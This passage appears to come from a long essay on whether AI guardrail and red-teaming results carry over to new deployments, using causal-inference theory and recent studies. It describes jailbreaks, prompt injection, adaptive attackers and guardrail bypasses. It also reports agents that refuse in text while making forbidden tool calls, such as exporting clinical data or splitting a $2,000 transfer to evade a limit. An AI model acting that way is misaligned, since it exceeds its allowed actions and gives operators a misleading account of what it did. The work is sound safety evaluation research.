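Statisticians state these formally. In *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018) assume that people with the same recorded characteristics would, on average, have the same outcome under a given treatment whether or not they were in the trial. They call this assumption strong and untestable, though researchers can check it if they have outcomes from the target population, which they usually don't.

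Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, add that the treatment and the way outcomes are measured must be the same in both settings. An operator who changes a guardrail's threshold has changed the treatment, and one who switches to a stricter judge has changed the measurement. Degtiar and Rose note that most available methods adjust only for differences between the people in the study and the people in the target population. The equivalent for guardrails is adjusting for differences between requests but not for differences between settings.

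### A group that nobody tested

Suppose the target is an agent, and 20% of the harmful requests reach it through tool results, such as web pages it opens. The study had no tool use. The other 80% divide 30/40/30 as before, so the guardrail blocks 73.5% of them, or 58.8% of all harmful requests.

The study had no results for requests like the remaining 20%, so they could add between 0 and 20 points. The overall block rate could be anywhere from 58.8% to 78.8%. Including more short English chats in the study would make the 95% figure more precise but would not narrow this range.

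An analyst could estimate the missing rate by fitting a statistical model to the other groups, but the estimate would come from the model's assumptions rather than from any test of tool results. An analyst who leaves tool results out of the calculation is also assuming that the guardrail does as well on them as it does on average across the other groups.

Not every gap between the tested conditions and the new deployment matters. Dahabreh and colleagues point out that results from a trial that recruited people only in certain places can still apply elsewhere if location makes no difference once researchers have accounted for the other factors. Similarly, it probably doesn't matter if the vendor never tested the guardrail on a Sunday.

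### A factor that nobody recorded

A missing factor is harder to notice, because the calculation still produces a number. Suppose that the guardrail reads only the first few pages of a long document. In the study, 60% of the long documents had the harmful request near the beginning. The guardrail caught all of those and missed the rest, so its success rate on long documents was 60%. In the target, only 10% of the long documents have the request near the beginning, so the guardrail blocks only 10% of them, and the overall rate is 53.5% instead of the predicted 73.5%. The analyst adjusted correctly for length but not for the position of the request, which determines whether the guardrail catches it in a long document.

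Pearl and Bareinboim have a similar example, in which researchers know people's language skills but not their ages. Skill doesn't affect the outcome, but age does, and skill varies with age. Suppose skill levels differ between Los Angeles, where the result was found, and New York. If New Yorkers are the same age as people in Los Angeles but learn languages younger, the result applies unchanged, and adjusting for skill would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the result needs an adjustment. The recorded data could look the same in either case, so researchers have to know why the cities differ to decide whether to adjust.

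Often the missing factor belongs to the setting as a whole. Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2018), in *From Local to Global*, used census data from around the world to repeat one natural experiment more than 100 times. They looked at whether mothers whose first two children were the same sex were more likely to have a third, and whether this affected their paid work. They then tried to predict the effect in one country and year from the effects in others. Facts about the country and year reduced the prediction errors more than facts about the individual women did.

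This is partly because the censuses recorded little about each woman, and some country-level facts, such as how many people were in paid work, were closely related to the outcomes. But a similar problem could arise when adjusting a guardrail's results using logs, which describe requests in detail and may contain very little about the harness that handles them.

Effects do sometimes hold across settings. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (Athey and Imbens, 2016) cites an analysis of seven randomised microfinance experiments that found remarkably consistent results. The paper recommends running experiments in several settings that differ in relevant ways, because agreement among them is then evidence that the differences don't matter much. Seven tests of a mitigation on nearly identical English-language chatbots would be much weaker evidence that it works elsewhere.

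### Selection diagrams

Pearl and Bareinboim record these assumptions in a selection diagram. It starts as an ordinary causal diagram, with arrows running from causes to effects. For the guardrail, arrows would run from a request's language and length to the guardrail's verdict, and from the verdict to whether a harmful answer gets out. The analyst then adds a square pointing to each variable whose value might be determined differently in the two settings. A square pointing to language, for example, means the mix of languages may differ.

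Leaving out a square is also an assumption. If no square points to the verdict, the analyst assumes that the guardrail reaches its verdicts the same way in both settings for requests of the same language and length.

The position of the squares determines what the analyst can do:

- If squares point only to language and length, adjusting for language and length is enough, because every difference between the settings affects the outcome through one of them.
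- If a square points to the verdict, perhaps because the target's harness cuts off long inputs before the guardrail reads them, adjusting for the mix won't be enough.
- If a square points to whether the guardrail is on, it makes no difference. Some operators may be keener to install guardrails than others, but testers who switch the guardrail on at random remove the influence of that choice.
- If squares point to everything, the settings may have nothing in common, and the study is no help.

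The simple formula also assumes that the guardrail doesn't change which group a case belongs to. The number of messages in a conversation is therefore a poor way to define groups, because a blocked attacker may send more messages. The right weights would then be the shares of conversations of each length in the target deployment with the guardrail on, which the operator may not know in advance.

Bareinboim and Pearl have also proved that their method is complete, meaning that it will find a formula for the effect whenever one can be derived from the assumptions in the diagram and the available data. If it fails, no other method can succeed without further assumptions.

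### Pearl and Cartwright

Cartwright and the economist Angus Deaton have argued that randomised trials deserve no special status and that researchers should combine them with many other kinds of evidence. In *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, Pearl (2018) welcomed the argument but was puzzled that they described how to combine the evidence so informally, when a mathematical theory of how to do it already existed.

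Deaton and Cartwright also objected that transporting a result brings back the problem that randomised trials are supposed to avoid, because researchers again need to know the causal structure. Pearl replied that transport requires a different and more manageable kind of knowledge. Researchers randomise because they may not know what leads people to take a treatment, but they may know much more about how two populations differ, especially when they recruited one of them. Pearl's reply is a good one for many guardrails, because an operator can measure the languages and lengths of incoming requests.

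In *Reflections on Randomized Control Trials*, Deaton and Cartwright (2018) recommend Pearl and Bareinboim's work, with caveats. They point out that knowing about some differences between two settings isn't enough, because wherever the diagram has no square marking a difference, it assumes the mechanism is the same in both. The theorems establish which facts must be true for a result to carry over, but Deaton and Cartwright are more concerned with what would justify believing those facts.

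They also note that the framework excludes causes that affect each other simultaneously, as supply, demand and price do. Causal relations can also change when a policy is expanded, as happened when California reduced class sizes. Adjusting for the mix of cases in an experiment wouldn't predict that change.

Pearl and Bareinboim are closer to Cartwright than the exchange suggests. They say themselves that their method depends on the analyst knowing enough to judge where the populations may differ. An analyst with that knowledge and data on the makeup of the target population can use the method to calculate the effect there, or to prove that it can't be calculated from what is available. People can ask Cartwright's questions about causal roles and support factors even when they know only that a filter worked somewhere. The answers don't give the size of the effect, but they help people decide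 what to put in the method's causal diagram.

An operator who moves a guardrail between two chat products with the same harness could therefore apply the formula with little preliminary work. The customer with the refund agent shouldn't, because they may not yet know that some emails bypass the filter, and a diagram that omits the bypass would lead to a precise but wrong answer.

### The extrapolator's circle

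Checking that two settings are similar enough can lead back to the extrapolator's circle. To know that the guardrail blocks 60% of harmful long documents in the target, the operator might have to test it on some of those documents, and would then no longer need the study. The philosopher of science Daniel Steel thinks a good method of extrapolation has to work when we know some things about the target but not enough to answer the question directly.

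Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues that adjusting for the mix doesn't escape the circle. He distinguishes three ways in which populations can differ:

- They can have different amounts of some factor, such as more long documents.
- The factor can have a different influence on the effect, as when length reduces the block rate more in one setting than in the other.
- The causal structure itself can be different, so that a step in one setting is missing in the other.

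Adjusting for the mix corrects for differences in how common a factor is, but not for differences in its effect. Khosrowi gives the example of extra tuition, which might make ordinary schooling more effective in one place by helping pupils review what they learned. Elsewhere, pupils who need extra tuition might be looked down on by others, and lose confidence and do worse on tests as a result. Counting the pupils who receive it in the second place would not help someone who wrongly assumed that it was beneficial there.

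### Comparing mechanisms

Steel proposes to avoid the circle by comparing mechanisms only at selected points. Researchers first work out how the cause produces its effect in the study population. They then identify the stages at which the target is likely to differ, and compare the two populations at those stages or later ones. Reiss explains that researchers can skip many of the earlier stages because a difference at one stage will affect the stages after it.

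Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison produced by mould. In experiments, it had caused cancer in several animal species, but its strength varied a lot because the species metabolised it differently. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer. Researchers wanted to know whether aflatoxin was also a cause. According to Steel, they could look at a late stage that any effect of aflatoxin had to pass through, without tracing the whole process in humans. If exposure had an effect at that stage, any earlier differences between humans and the animals hadn't stopped the process.

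Khosrowi accepts that this is promising but thinks it worked partly because the exposure and the cancers had already happened. Researchers only had to find out whether one had caused the other, which he calls *attributive* extrapolation. People choosing a policy usually need *predictive* extrapolation, because nobody has introduced the policy in the target yet.

He illustrates the difference with bed nets, which prevent malaria only if people hang them up properly. In some places, people have used them as fishing nets instead. If nobody has ever handed out nets in the target, existing data on nets and infections there will not show what people would do with them. Handing some out would show this, but that would be an experiment in the target, so the reasoning would be circular again.

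Khosrowi suggests using qualitative evidence. Researchers could test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask local people whether they would sleep under the nets or fish with them. People may misjudge what they'll do or have reasons to mislead the researchers, and their answers won't show how large the effect is. But they could make it more reasonable to assume that the mechanism is the same, and researchers could then use the transport formula to estimate the size of the effect.

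Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021) argue in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation* that extrapolation doesn't always require evidence of mechanisms. That seems right when a result has held up across many varied settings, but few guardrails have a record like that.

Unlike people who distribute bed nets, operators of guardrails can test parts of the mechanism separately. They can set the guardrail to flag a harmless code word, put the word in an email and see whether the agent stops. This checks the route from the inbox to the blocked payment, but not how well the guardrail recognises real attacks. They can also run the guardrail on last month's traffic, without letting it block anything, to find the mix of languages and lengths and the rate of false alarms. That traffic would probably include too few attacks to measure the block rate in each group, and none from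 people who had already learned to get around the guardrail. Operators would therefore still need the study's block rates, and some test attacks of the kind whose block rate seems most likely to differ from the study's.

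## What a red-teaming result establishes

Testers get those block rates from red-teaming, which is also the usual evidence for the first premise, that the mitigation worked in the original deployment. The vendor of Portcullis found an attack success rate of 40% without the filter and 2% with it. These rates support the premise only if both correctly measure the same thing. Even then, the 2% applies to a narrower range of attacks than most readers would assume.

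### What goes into an attack success rate

The attack success rate depends first on which requests the testers count as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at a published list of 160 "harmful" requests, which different models had answered 31% to 52% of the time without any jailbreak. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten were about political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering would clearly break the provider's rules in one of these ten cases, might break them in seven, and wouldn't in the other two. A model could have a high attack success rate on this list just by answering ordinary questions.

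The wording of a request doesn't always show whether it is harmful. Security professionals hired to find weaknesses break into their clients' systems in much the same way criminals do. Anthropic, explaining the safeguards on its model Fable 5, notes that the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. It expected to block such requests until it could better restrict access to people it knows. Testers who count every answer to these requests as a success will report a higher success rate than testers who count only the answers that help criminals.

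Attackers also differ in how long they keep trying. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, then:

*Probability of at least one success in K tries = 1 − (1 − p)^K*

With *p* at 1%, an attacker has a 1% chance of success with one try and about a 60% chance with 90. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the number of tries can matter. On one small model, one attack method succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 answers per request, and another succeeded on 32% with only one. When they allowed both methods at most five answers, the first method's success rate fell to 16% and the second's rose to 66%. The second comparison also gave the first method fewer starting points for its search, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.

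The testers then have to combine the attempts into a single rate. Suppose they attack 50 scenarios 200 times each, and 30 of the scenarios have exactly one success while the other 20 have none. The success rate is 0.3% of attempts but 60% of scenarios, and researchers call both the "attack success rate". Disclosures don't always include enough information to convert one into the other. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, which found harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the report doesn't give the number of harmful answers.

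Finally, an attack's measured success rate depends on how the answers are judged. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attack methods on three models, with 50 requests each, and scored the results in several ways. One method succeeded in 96.0% of cases on a keyword check, which counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. It succeeded in 2.7% when a language model scored the answers partly on whether they were specific and convincing. The method ranked first of the eight on the keyword check and last with the stricter judge. The researchers read one model's answers and found that 31 of 50 only gave back a version of the request.

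People also disagree about whether an attack succeeded. A researcher claimed in 2026 to have broken Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic disputed the claim, Kovacs reported in *SecurityWeek*. The company said some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public.

### When two rates are comparable

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison of two rates is meaningful if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each estimate is accurate. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it had.

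They found a similar mismatch in a well-known jailbreaking paper, which reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The paper's method drew 392 answers to each request, and one successful answer was essentially enough, while the rival drew only one answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone could achieve by sending 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, 50 times each, with a setting that makes its answers more random. The model gave at least one successful answer to 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, although the judges weren't identical. Much of the success credited to clever attacks may therefore come from repeated attempts.

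The second condition can fail even if everyone uses the same judge, because a judge may make different mistakes on different systems:

*Measured rate = (share of successes the judge recognises × true rate) + (share of failures it counts as successes × (1 − true rate))*

Suppose two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the answers from each. On the first system, it recognises 76% of successful attacks and counts 16% of failed ones as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. On the second, it recognises 90% and miscounts 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second system looks less safe, although attacks succeed equally often on both. In one comparison cited by Chouldechova and colleagues, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge reversed the order, with 64%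 for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Labs often compare models on results like these. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, a close relation of Fable 5, had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. (In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in content that an agent will read.) Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about the open model Beam, urges caution about comparing models on another Gray Swan test. Gray Swan had trained that test's automated attacker against Claude models, so it might be less effective against other companies' models and make them look safer than they are.

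A vendor testing a guardrail has an easier job, because it can send the same attacks to the same chatbot the same number of times with the guardrail on and then off. But the judge's errors can still bias the comparison. If the chatbot refuses all 200 attacks and the judge mistakes 10% of its refusals for harmful answers, the vendor would count 20 successes without the guardrail. With the guardrail on, every attack gets a fixed message that the judge always scores correctly, so the vendor would count none. The guardrail would appear to have stopped 20 successful attacks although none had succeeded, and the first premise would be false.

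### One success, or none in a thousand

If testers make a system produce a harmful output, and they can reproduce it and confirm that it is harmful, they have shown that the system has that weakness in that setting, however many other attempts fail. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof", and it doesn't require a meaningful success rate.

Failure to find a weakness is harder to interpret. Suppose that testers make 1,000 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were *p*, the probability of this would be (1 − *p*)^1000. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

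*(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003*

If a red team makes 1,000 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. For any large number of attempts *n* with no successes, the upper limit is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. At a rate of 0.3%, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once.

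The attempts must also be independent, and red-teaming attempts often aren't. Testers tend to write many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one is likely to refuse its close relatives. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, in which prompts come in families of size *m* with a correlation *ρ* between their results:

*Effective number of prompts = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)*

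With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 526 independent ones, which puts the upper limit at roughly 0.6%. By this reckoning, an expert who sends 100 messages, adjusting each in response to the last answer, has made one attempt.

Most importantly, the limit applies only to requests drawn the same way as those in the test. Suppose the 1,000 attempts were all short messages typed to a chatbot, and 5% of the attacks on the refund agent arrive in attachments that the filter can't read. If all of those succeed, the attack success rate on the agent is at least 5%. This doesn't contradict the 0.3% limit, because the test included no attachments.

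### How much a clean run is worth

A red-teaming run with no harmful outputs is strong evidence about common failures but almost no evidence about rare ones. Kaur measures the strength of this evidence by comparing how likely a clean run is if a model's harm rate is *p* and if it is half of *p*. For AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, a clean run is almost 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%.

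Kaur also calculates how often a model with a given harm rate would pass a test without a single harmful output:

| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

The eight public test suites that Kaur examined have between 250 and 2,100 items. In simulations with 8,000 runs for each suite and harm rate, none had even a 60% chance of detecting that the harm rate had fallen from 1% to 0.5% with a new model. An 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. These calculations assume harm rates taken from published estimates, so they show what tests of this size can detect and don't measure how safe any model is.

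Kaur concludes that when the harm rate in question is above about 0.13%, a clean run on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a run with only one harmful output. This is less surprising than it sounds. At 1%, the riskier model would produce about five harmful outputs and the safer one two or three, so a run with only one is also evidence for the safer model, and a clean run is stronger evidence for it.

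Using a better attacker can make a red-teaming result more informative than adding prompts would. Suppose that a red team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. It is then nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one. If it instead breaks 85% of acceptable models, it is only one and a half times as likely to fail against an acceptable model. A high success rate against unsafe models is therefore not enough to make a red team's failures informative. Kaur recommends trying the attack on a model known to have the dangerous ability, to find out how often it succeeds there.

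*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs in which AI models tried to break into the same vulnerable computer system. Gemini Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85% of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56%. A single test with GPT-4o-mini would therefore have had a 44% chance of falling short of full success, even though the target was equally vulnerable every time.

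Kaur also compared the text of two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This is weak evidence that the tests are unrealistic, because most real queries aren't attacks. As Kaur acknowledges, the prompts could differ from ordinary traffic and still resemble what attackers send.

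### The internal-validity trap

Gaikwad (2026) writes in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that people in other fields have mistaken an evaluation's internal validity for evidence about cases the evaluation leaves out.

In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines and found that nearly all of it exploited faulty implementation, mistakes in deployment or weaknesses in the procedures people followed. Hardly any of it involved breaking the mathematics, although academic cryptographers had judged systems by their mathematical strength for about two decades.

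The pulse oximeter is another example. It estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin, and manufacturers calibrated it mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that Black patients were nearly three times as likely as white patients to have dangerously low oxygen that the device read as normal.

Gaikwad looked for the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. In English, none of 75 harmful requests got an unsafe answer. In translations into five other languages, 35 of 375 did, or 9.3%. By the rule of three, the English result gives an upper limit of about 4% on the rate of unsafe answers. That limit may be correct for English requests of this kind, but the rate in the other languages was more than twice as high.

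The experiment has weaknesses, and Gaikwad presents it only as an existence proof. Software translated the requests, and a small classifier judged the answers and may have made more mistakes in languages other than English. The 375 requests were the same 75 in five translations, but Gaikwad's significance test treats them as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

Gaikwad argues that automated red-teaming can search a list of harms very efficiently but is unlikely to reveal harms missing from the list. Finding those usually takes people who know the places where the system will operate. Gaikwad says this claim would be refuted if, for example, an automated attacker with an English-centred list found local harms as often as local people do.

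### How far the parallels hold

Cryptography is the closer parallel, because it also faces deliberate attackers. But AI developers are in a worse position than cryptographers were. A security proof covers every attack that satisfies its assumptions, including attacks nobody has thought of, whereas a red-teaming result supports safety only against attempts similar to those the testers made. New attacks may therefore succeed even within the category the testers examined.

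The errors in pulse oximeters were much more stable, because patients' skin does not change in response to the device. Once researchers know the error for each skin tone, they can use the transport formula to predict how the device will perform in a particular hospital.

The medical history only partly supports Gaikwad's suggestion that such failures stay hidden until outsiders look for them. Researchers described the oximeters' error in 2005, fifteen years before the study of Black and white patients. In Gaikwad's other medical example, a US Food and Drug Administration policy deliberately excluded women who could become pregnant from most early drug trials between 1977 and 1993. In both cases, the gap remained for years even though some people knew about it. More varied red teams may find more faults, but somebody also has to be responsible for fixing them.

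### Attackers respond to defences

The Lucas critique applies to filters because attackers change their methods in response to them. Antibiotics are probably the nearest medical equivalent, since bacteria evolve resistance to them. Unlike bacteria, attackers can deliberately learn from each blocked attempt, change their approach within minutes and tell other people what worked.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* includes tests with and without this kind of response. In one, 13 models each had to continue a fixed sequence of events that led to a harmful action. Eight of them, including Beam, never took it. In the other, an automated attacker spent up to 15 turns trying to get the model to do something harmful, adjusting its requests based on the model's answers. The same eight models complied between 4.4% and 37.0% of the time. The scenarios and scoring differed, so adaptation may not account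 for all of the increase. Still, the first test did not reveal the large differences between these eight models.

The report's prompt-injection results show a similar contrast. Reflection added a short instruction telling the agent to ignore commands in the content it reads. On one benchmark, a single fixed attack message succeeded against Beam in 3.6% of 560 episodes without the instruction and in none with it. The report warns that the failure rate against other attacks may not be zero. Gray Swan's automated attacker, which could make up to 200 attempts per scenario, rarely succeeded on any one prompt-injection attempt but could find a working attack in most scenarios. Gray Swan used different software around the model, so its results don't directly test the instruction.

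Larger models have the same problem. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested the two models on 7,826 harmful goals and had a panel of three other models check each apparent success. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost always failed. Most of the remaining successes came from attackers that revised their attempts as they went. A developer who tested only the fixed attacks would have concluded that the models were almost unbreakable.

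### What still carries over

A red-teaming result establishes a minimum level of weakness for the system that the testers attacked. If they found four ways through, there are at least four, and further testing can only add to the list. A developer could argue that this makes the result useful for other deployments, but the testers established the minimum only for the system they attacked.

Another deployment may lack some of the weaknesses found in the first. The refund agent may use a different model or need a manager's approval for large payments, and either could stop an attack that worked on the chatbot. The rate in ordinary use could also be lower than 2% if the testers chose attacks that were unusually difficult to stop.

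A list of known faults is more useful, because people can test each one again. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that the security company 0DIN retested jailbreaks it already knew about. Of these, 130 worked on Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5, which 0DIN lost access to before it had finished testing.

The fall from 130 to 11 is encouraging but harder to interpret. Developers train new models on the failures that red teams report, as Reflection did with Beam. A model may therefore resist the old attacks because it has learned to recognise them, but be less resistant to new ones. Testers can check for this by adding new attacks to the old list.

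The customer with the refund agent should ask the vendor for the ten attacks that got past Portcullis, including the six that the chatbot then refused, because the agent might not refuse them. Trying all ten on a copy of the agent would take very little time. If any of them works, the customer has found a fault in the agent itself. If none works, the customer has learned only that those ten attacks fail, not whether others would.

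## Whether the mitigation does the same job: refusals in chat and in tool use

Of the ten attacks that got past Portcullis in the vendor's test, the chatbot refused six. Each refusal prevented the harm because the chatbot could only write answers. The refund agent, however, can write that it won't issue a refund and still issue one.

An agent produces text that the user reads and tool calls that the harness carries out. A refusal in the text doesn't cancel a tool call. "Outputs a refusal" is therefore too concrete a description of what refusal training has to achieve in an agent, just as "hands over the project's food" was too concrete in Bangladesh. "Declines to bring about the harm" could be true in both chat and tool use. A model does this in chat by writing a refusal, but when it has tools, it also has to avoid making the harmful call.

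Refusal training mostly rewards the right text, so it may teach a model to say it won't do something without teaching it not to do it. This casts doubt on the second premise, that the mitigation plays the same causal role in tool use as in chat.

### Refusing and acting in the same run

In *Mind the GAP* (2026), Cartagena and Teixeira measured how often models refuse a request in text while carrying it out through a tool call. In February 2026 they gave six leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, simulated jobs in six fields such as pharmaceuticals, finance and law, each with a few mock tools that returned invented records. They made seven kinds of improper request, most of them jailbreaks, along with some legitimate ones. They also varied the wording and the system prompt, which brought the total to 17,420 runs.

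One program checked each run for forbidden tool calls, and another checked whether the model's final message was a refusal. In one run, a model told the user it had to follow data-protection rules, but it had also queried clinical data and exported a document.

One version of the system prompt told the models to check that every action was authorised, and to explain why they couldn't comply if a request seemed to violate privacy rules. The models still refused and made a forbidden call in the same run 219 times, about 5% of the improper requests made under that prompt. All six models did this at least occasionally. As a share of refusals, the rate could be much higher. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79%. Claude did so in 7% of its refusals.

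Some of these refusals may still have been useful. The program looked for a refusal in the model's message after its last tool call, so it could count a refusal from a model that had already fetched a confidential file but declined to pass it on. That refusal keeps the file from the person who asked for it, but a refusal written after a payment comes too late to stop the payment. A written refusal can therefore prevent harm only when the harm would come from what the user reads, rather than from the tool call itself.

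*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) studied a tool that only fetches web pages. Across seven small open models, 34% of the calls made for harmful requests came with a written refusal. Fetching a page does little harm, so many of those refusals probably came in time to prevent it. But a model can also do harm without calling a tool. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 8% of the harmful requests, yet it gave harmful answers to 67% of them, mostly from what it already knew. Testers therefore have to check both the calls and the text.

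*Mind the GAP* establishes that what a model refuses in words can differ from what it refuses in action. The models had tools in every run, so the paper does not compare chatbots with agents, although later papers sometimes describe it that way. To find out whether a refusal carries over from chat to tool use, researchers have to make the same request with and without tools.

### The same request with and without tools

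In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared refusals in chat and in tool use with 2,304 prompts, arranged in sets of three. For each set, they gave the same request to a model without tools, to that model with tools, and to the model with tools and jailbreak-style pressure. Half of the sets (384) were harmful and half were harmless.

The requests came from finance, healthcare, education and law. Each field had five tools, for jobs such as wiring money or changing a student's grade, and each tool had one forbidden action, for a total of 20 forbidden actions. A program could detect each one from the tool call itself, for example if the model requested protected health data or left a required approval blank. The program also flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of the harmless runs with tools, so false alarms could explain only a small part of the results. A language model judged whether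 the chat answers were refusals.

Their main measure is *conditioned divergence*:

*Conditioned divergence = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools ÷ all requests refused in chat*

Qwen3-14B, for example, refused 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools, it made an unsafe call for 150 of those 289, so its conditioned divergence is 52%. The measure counts only requests that the model refused in chat, so a model doesn't get a worse score just for refusing less often in chat.

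| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Conditioned divergence | Conditioned divergence under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 11% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The chat results poorly predict the other results in the table. Llama and Qwen refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen's divergence was more than twice Llama's. Adding pressure worsened the results for Qwen and Mistral but had little or no effect on the other three models.

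### A model that rarely calls tools

Command-R and Qwen refused at similar rates in chat, but Command-R's divergence was about a fifth of Qwen's. Command-R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe, so its lower divergence doesn't show that its refusals would carry over better to the refund agent.

*Unsafe-call rate = share of requests with a tool call × share of those calls that are unsafe*

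For Command-R, this is 11% × 100% = 11%. In another of the paper's tests, Qwen called a tool for 61% of harmful requests, and 88% of those calls were unsafe, which gives 54%. Command-R's result is lower only because it called tools less often.

It also called a tool for only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama, so it might make a poor refund agent. An operator who encouraged it to use tools more could lose much of the apparent safety, since its divergence rose from 8% to 18% when the system prompt encouraged tool use.

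Cartagena and Teixeira found a similar pattern in larger models. With a neutral system prompt, Claude made no forbidden call in 80% of runs with improper requests, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. But Claude used no tools in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, the six models avoided forbidden calls 11% to 24% of the time. That comparison is somewhat unfair to Claude, because Claude may decline requests by not using tools, in which case counting only runs with a call leaves out most of its successes.

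### Did the tools make the difference?

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, the wording of the prompts changed along with the tools. The chat prompts didn't mention tools, while the tool-use prompts asked for particular ones. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the remaining failures to the tools alone.

Another weakness of the measure is that it includes only requests that the model refused in chat, so any inconsistency in the model's behaviour counts as an effect of the tools. If the researchers had reworded each chat prompt and asked again, the model would probably have answered some requests it had refused. The sets didn't include a second chat prompt, so nobody knows how much of the divergence would have appeared without tools.

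*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compares how models responded to identical prompts with and without tools. The models handled bank transfers, with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a rule against splitting larger payments to get around the limit. Without tools, Llama 3.1 70B never suggested breaking the rules. With tools, it broke them or tried to in 63% of runs with plain requests, and in 12% to 85% of runs with other framings, such as an emergency. In one example, a model refused in chat to move $2,000, but with tools it sent the money as two transfers of $1,000.

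This resembles the refund agent much more closely than a request for dangerous information does. But it covers only a single task and two older models, and only Llama's result is clear. According to the paper's abstract, both models complied perfectly in text, but the other model, Mistral 7B, broke the rules in up to 18% of its text-only answers to some kinds of request.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, split the move from chat to tools into steps. They gave eight open models the same harmful tasks under several conditions. The results for the models with the largest and smallest falls were:

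| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B refused | Gemma-4-12B refused |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 94% | 94% |
| System prompt for an agent, but no tools | 96% | 94% |
| Tools visible, with an instruction to reply in prose | 40% | 85% |
| Tools visible, with an instruction to use them | 10% | 78% |

Describing the model as an agent made little difference to refusals in most of the eight models. Refusals fell in all eight once the tools were visible, even though the researchers told the models to reply in prose. These rates cover every task, including those that a model didn't refuse in chat, so they avoid the selection problem in conditioned divergence. But part of the fall could come from the change in scoring, because a language model judged the refusals in chat, while a program looked for harmful calls when the tools were visible.

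Together, these experiments make it unlikely that wording explains the whole gap. They don't establish how large the gap would be for a particular agent, since the fall ranged from 16 to 84 percentage points across the eight models.

### A weaker refusal signal

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They recorded each model's activations just before it began to answer and averaged them separately for harmful and harmless chat prompts. The difference between the two averages is a pattern that tends to appear when a request is harmful. A run's refusal signal is how strongly it matches this pattern.

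The signal was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models, and barely changed in Llama. In all five, a weak signal predicted unsafe calls, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86, depending on the model. This means that a randomly chosen run with an unsafe call would have a weaker signal than a randomly chosen run without one 76% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

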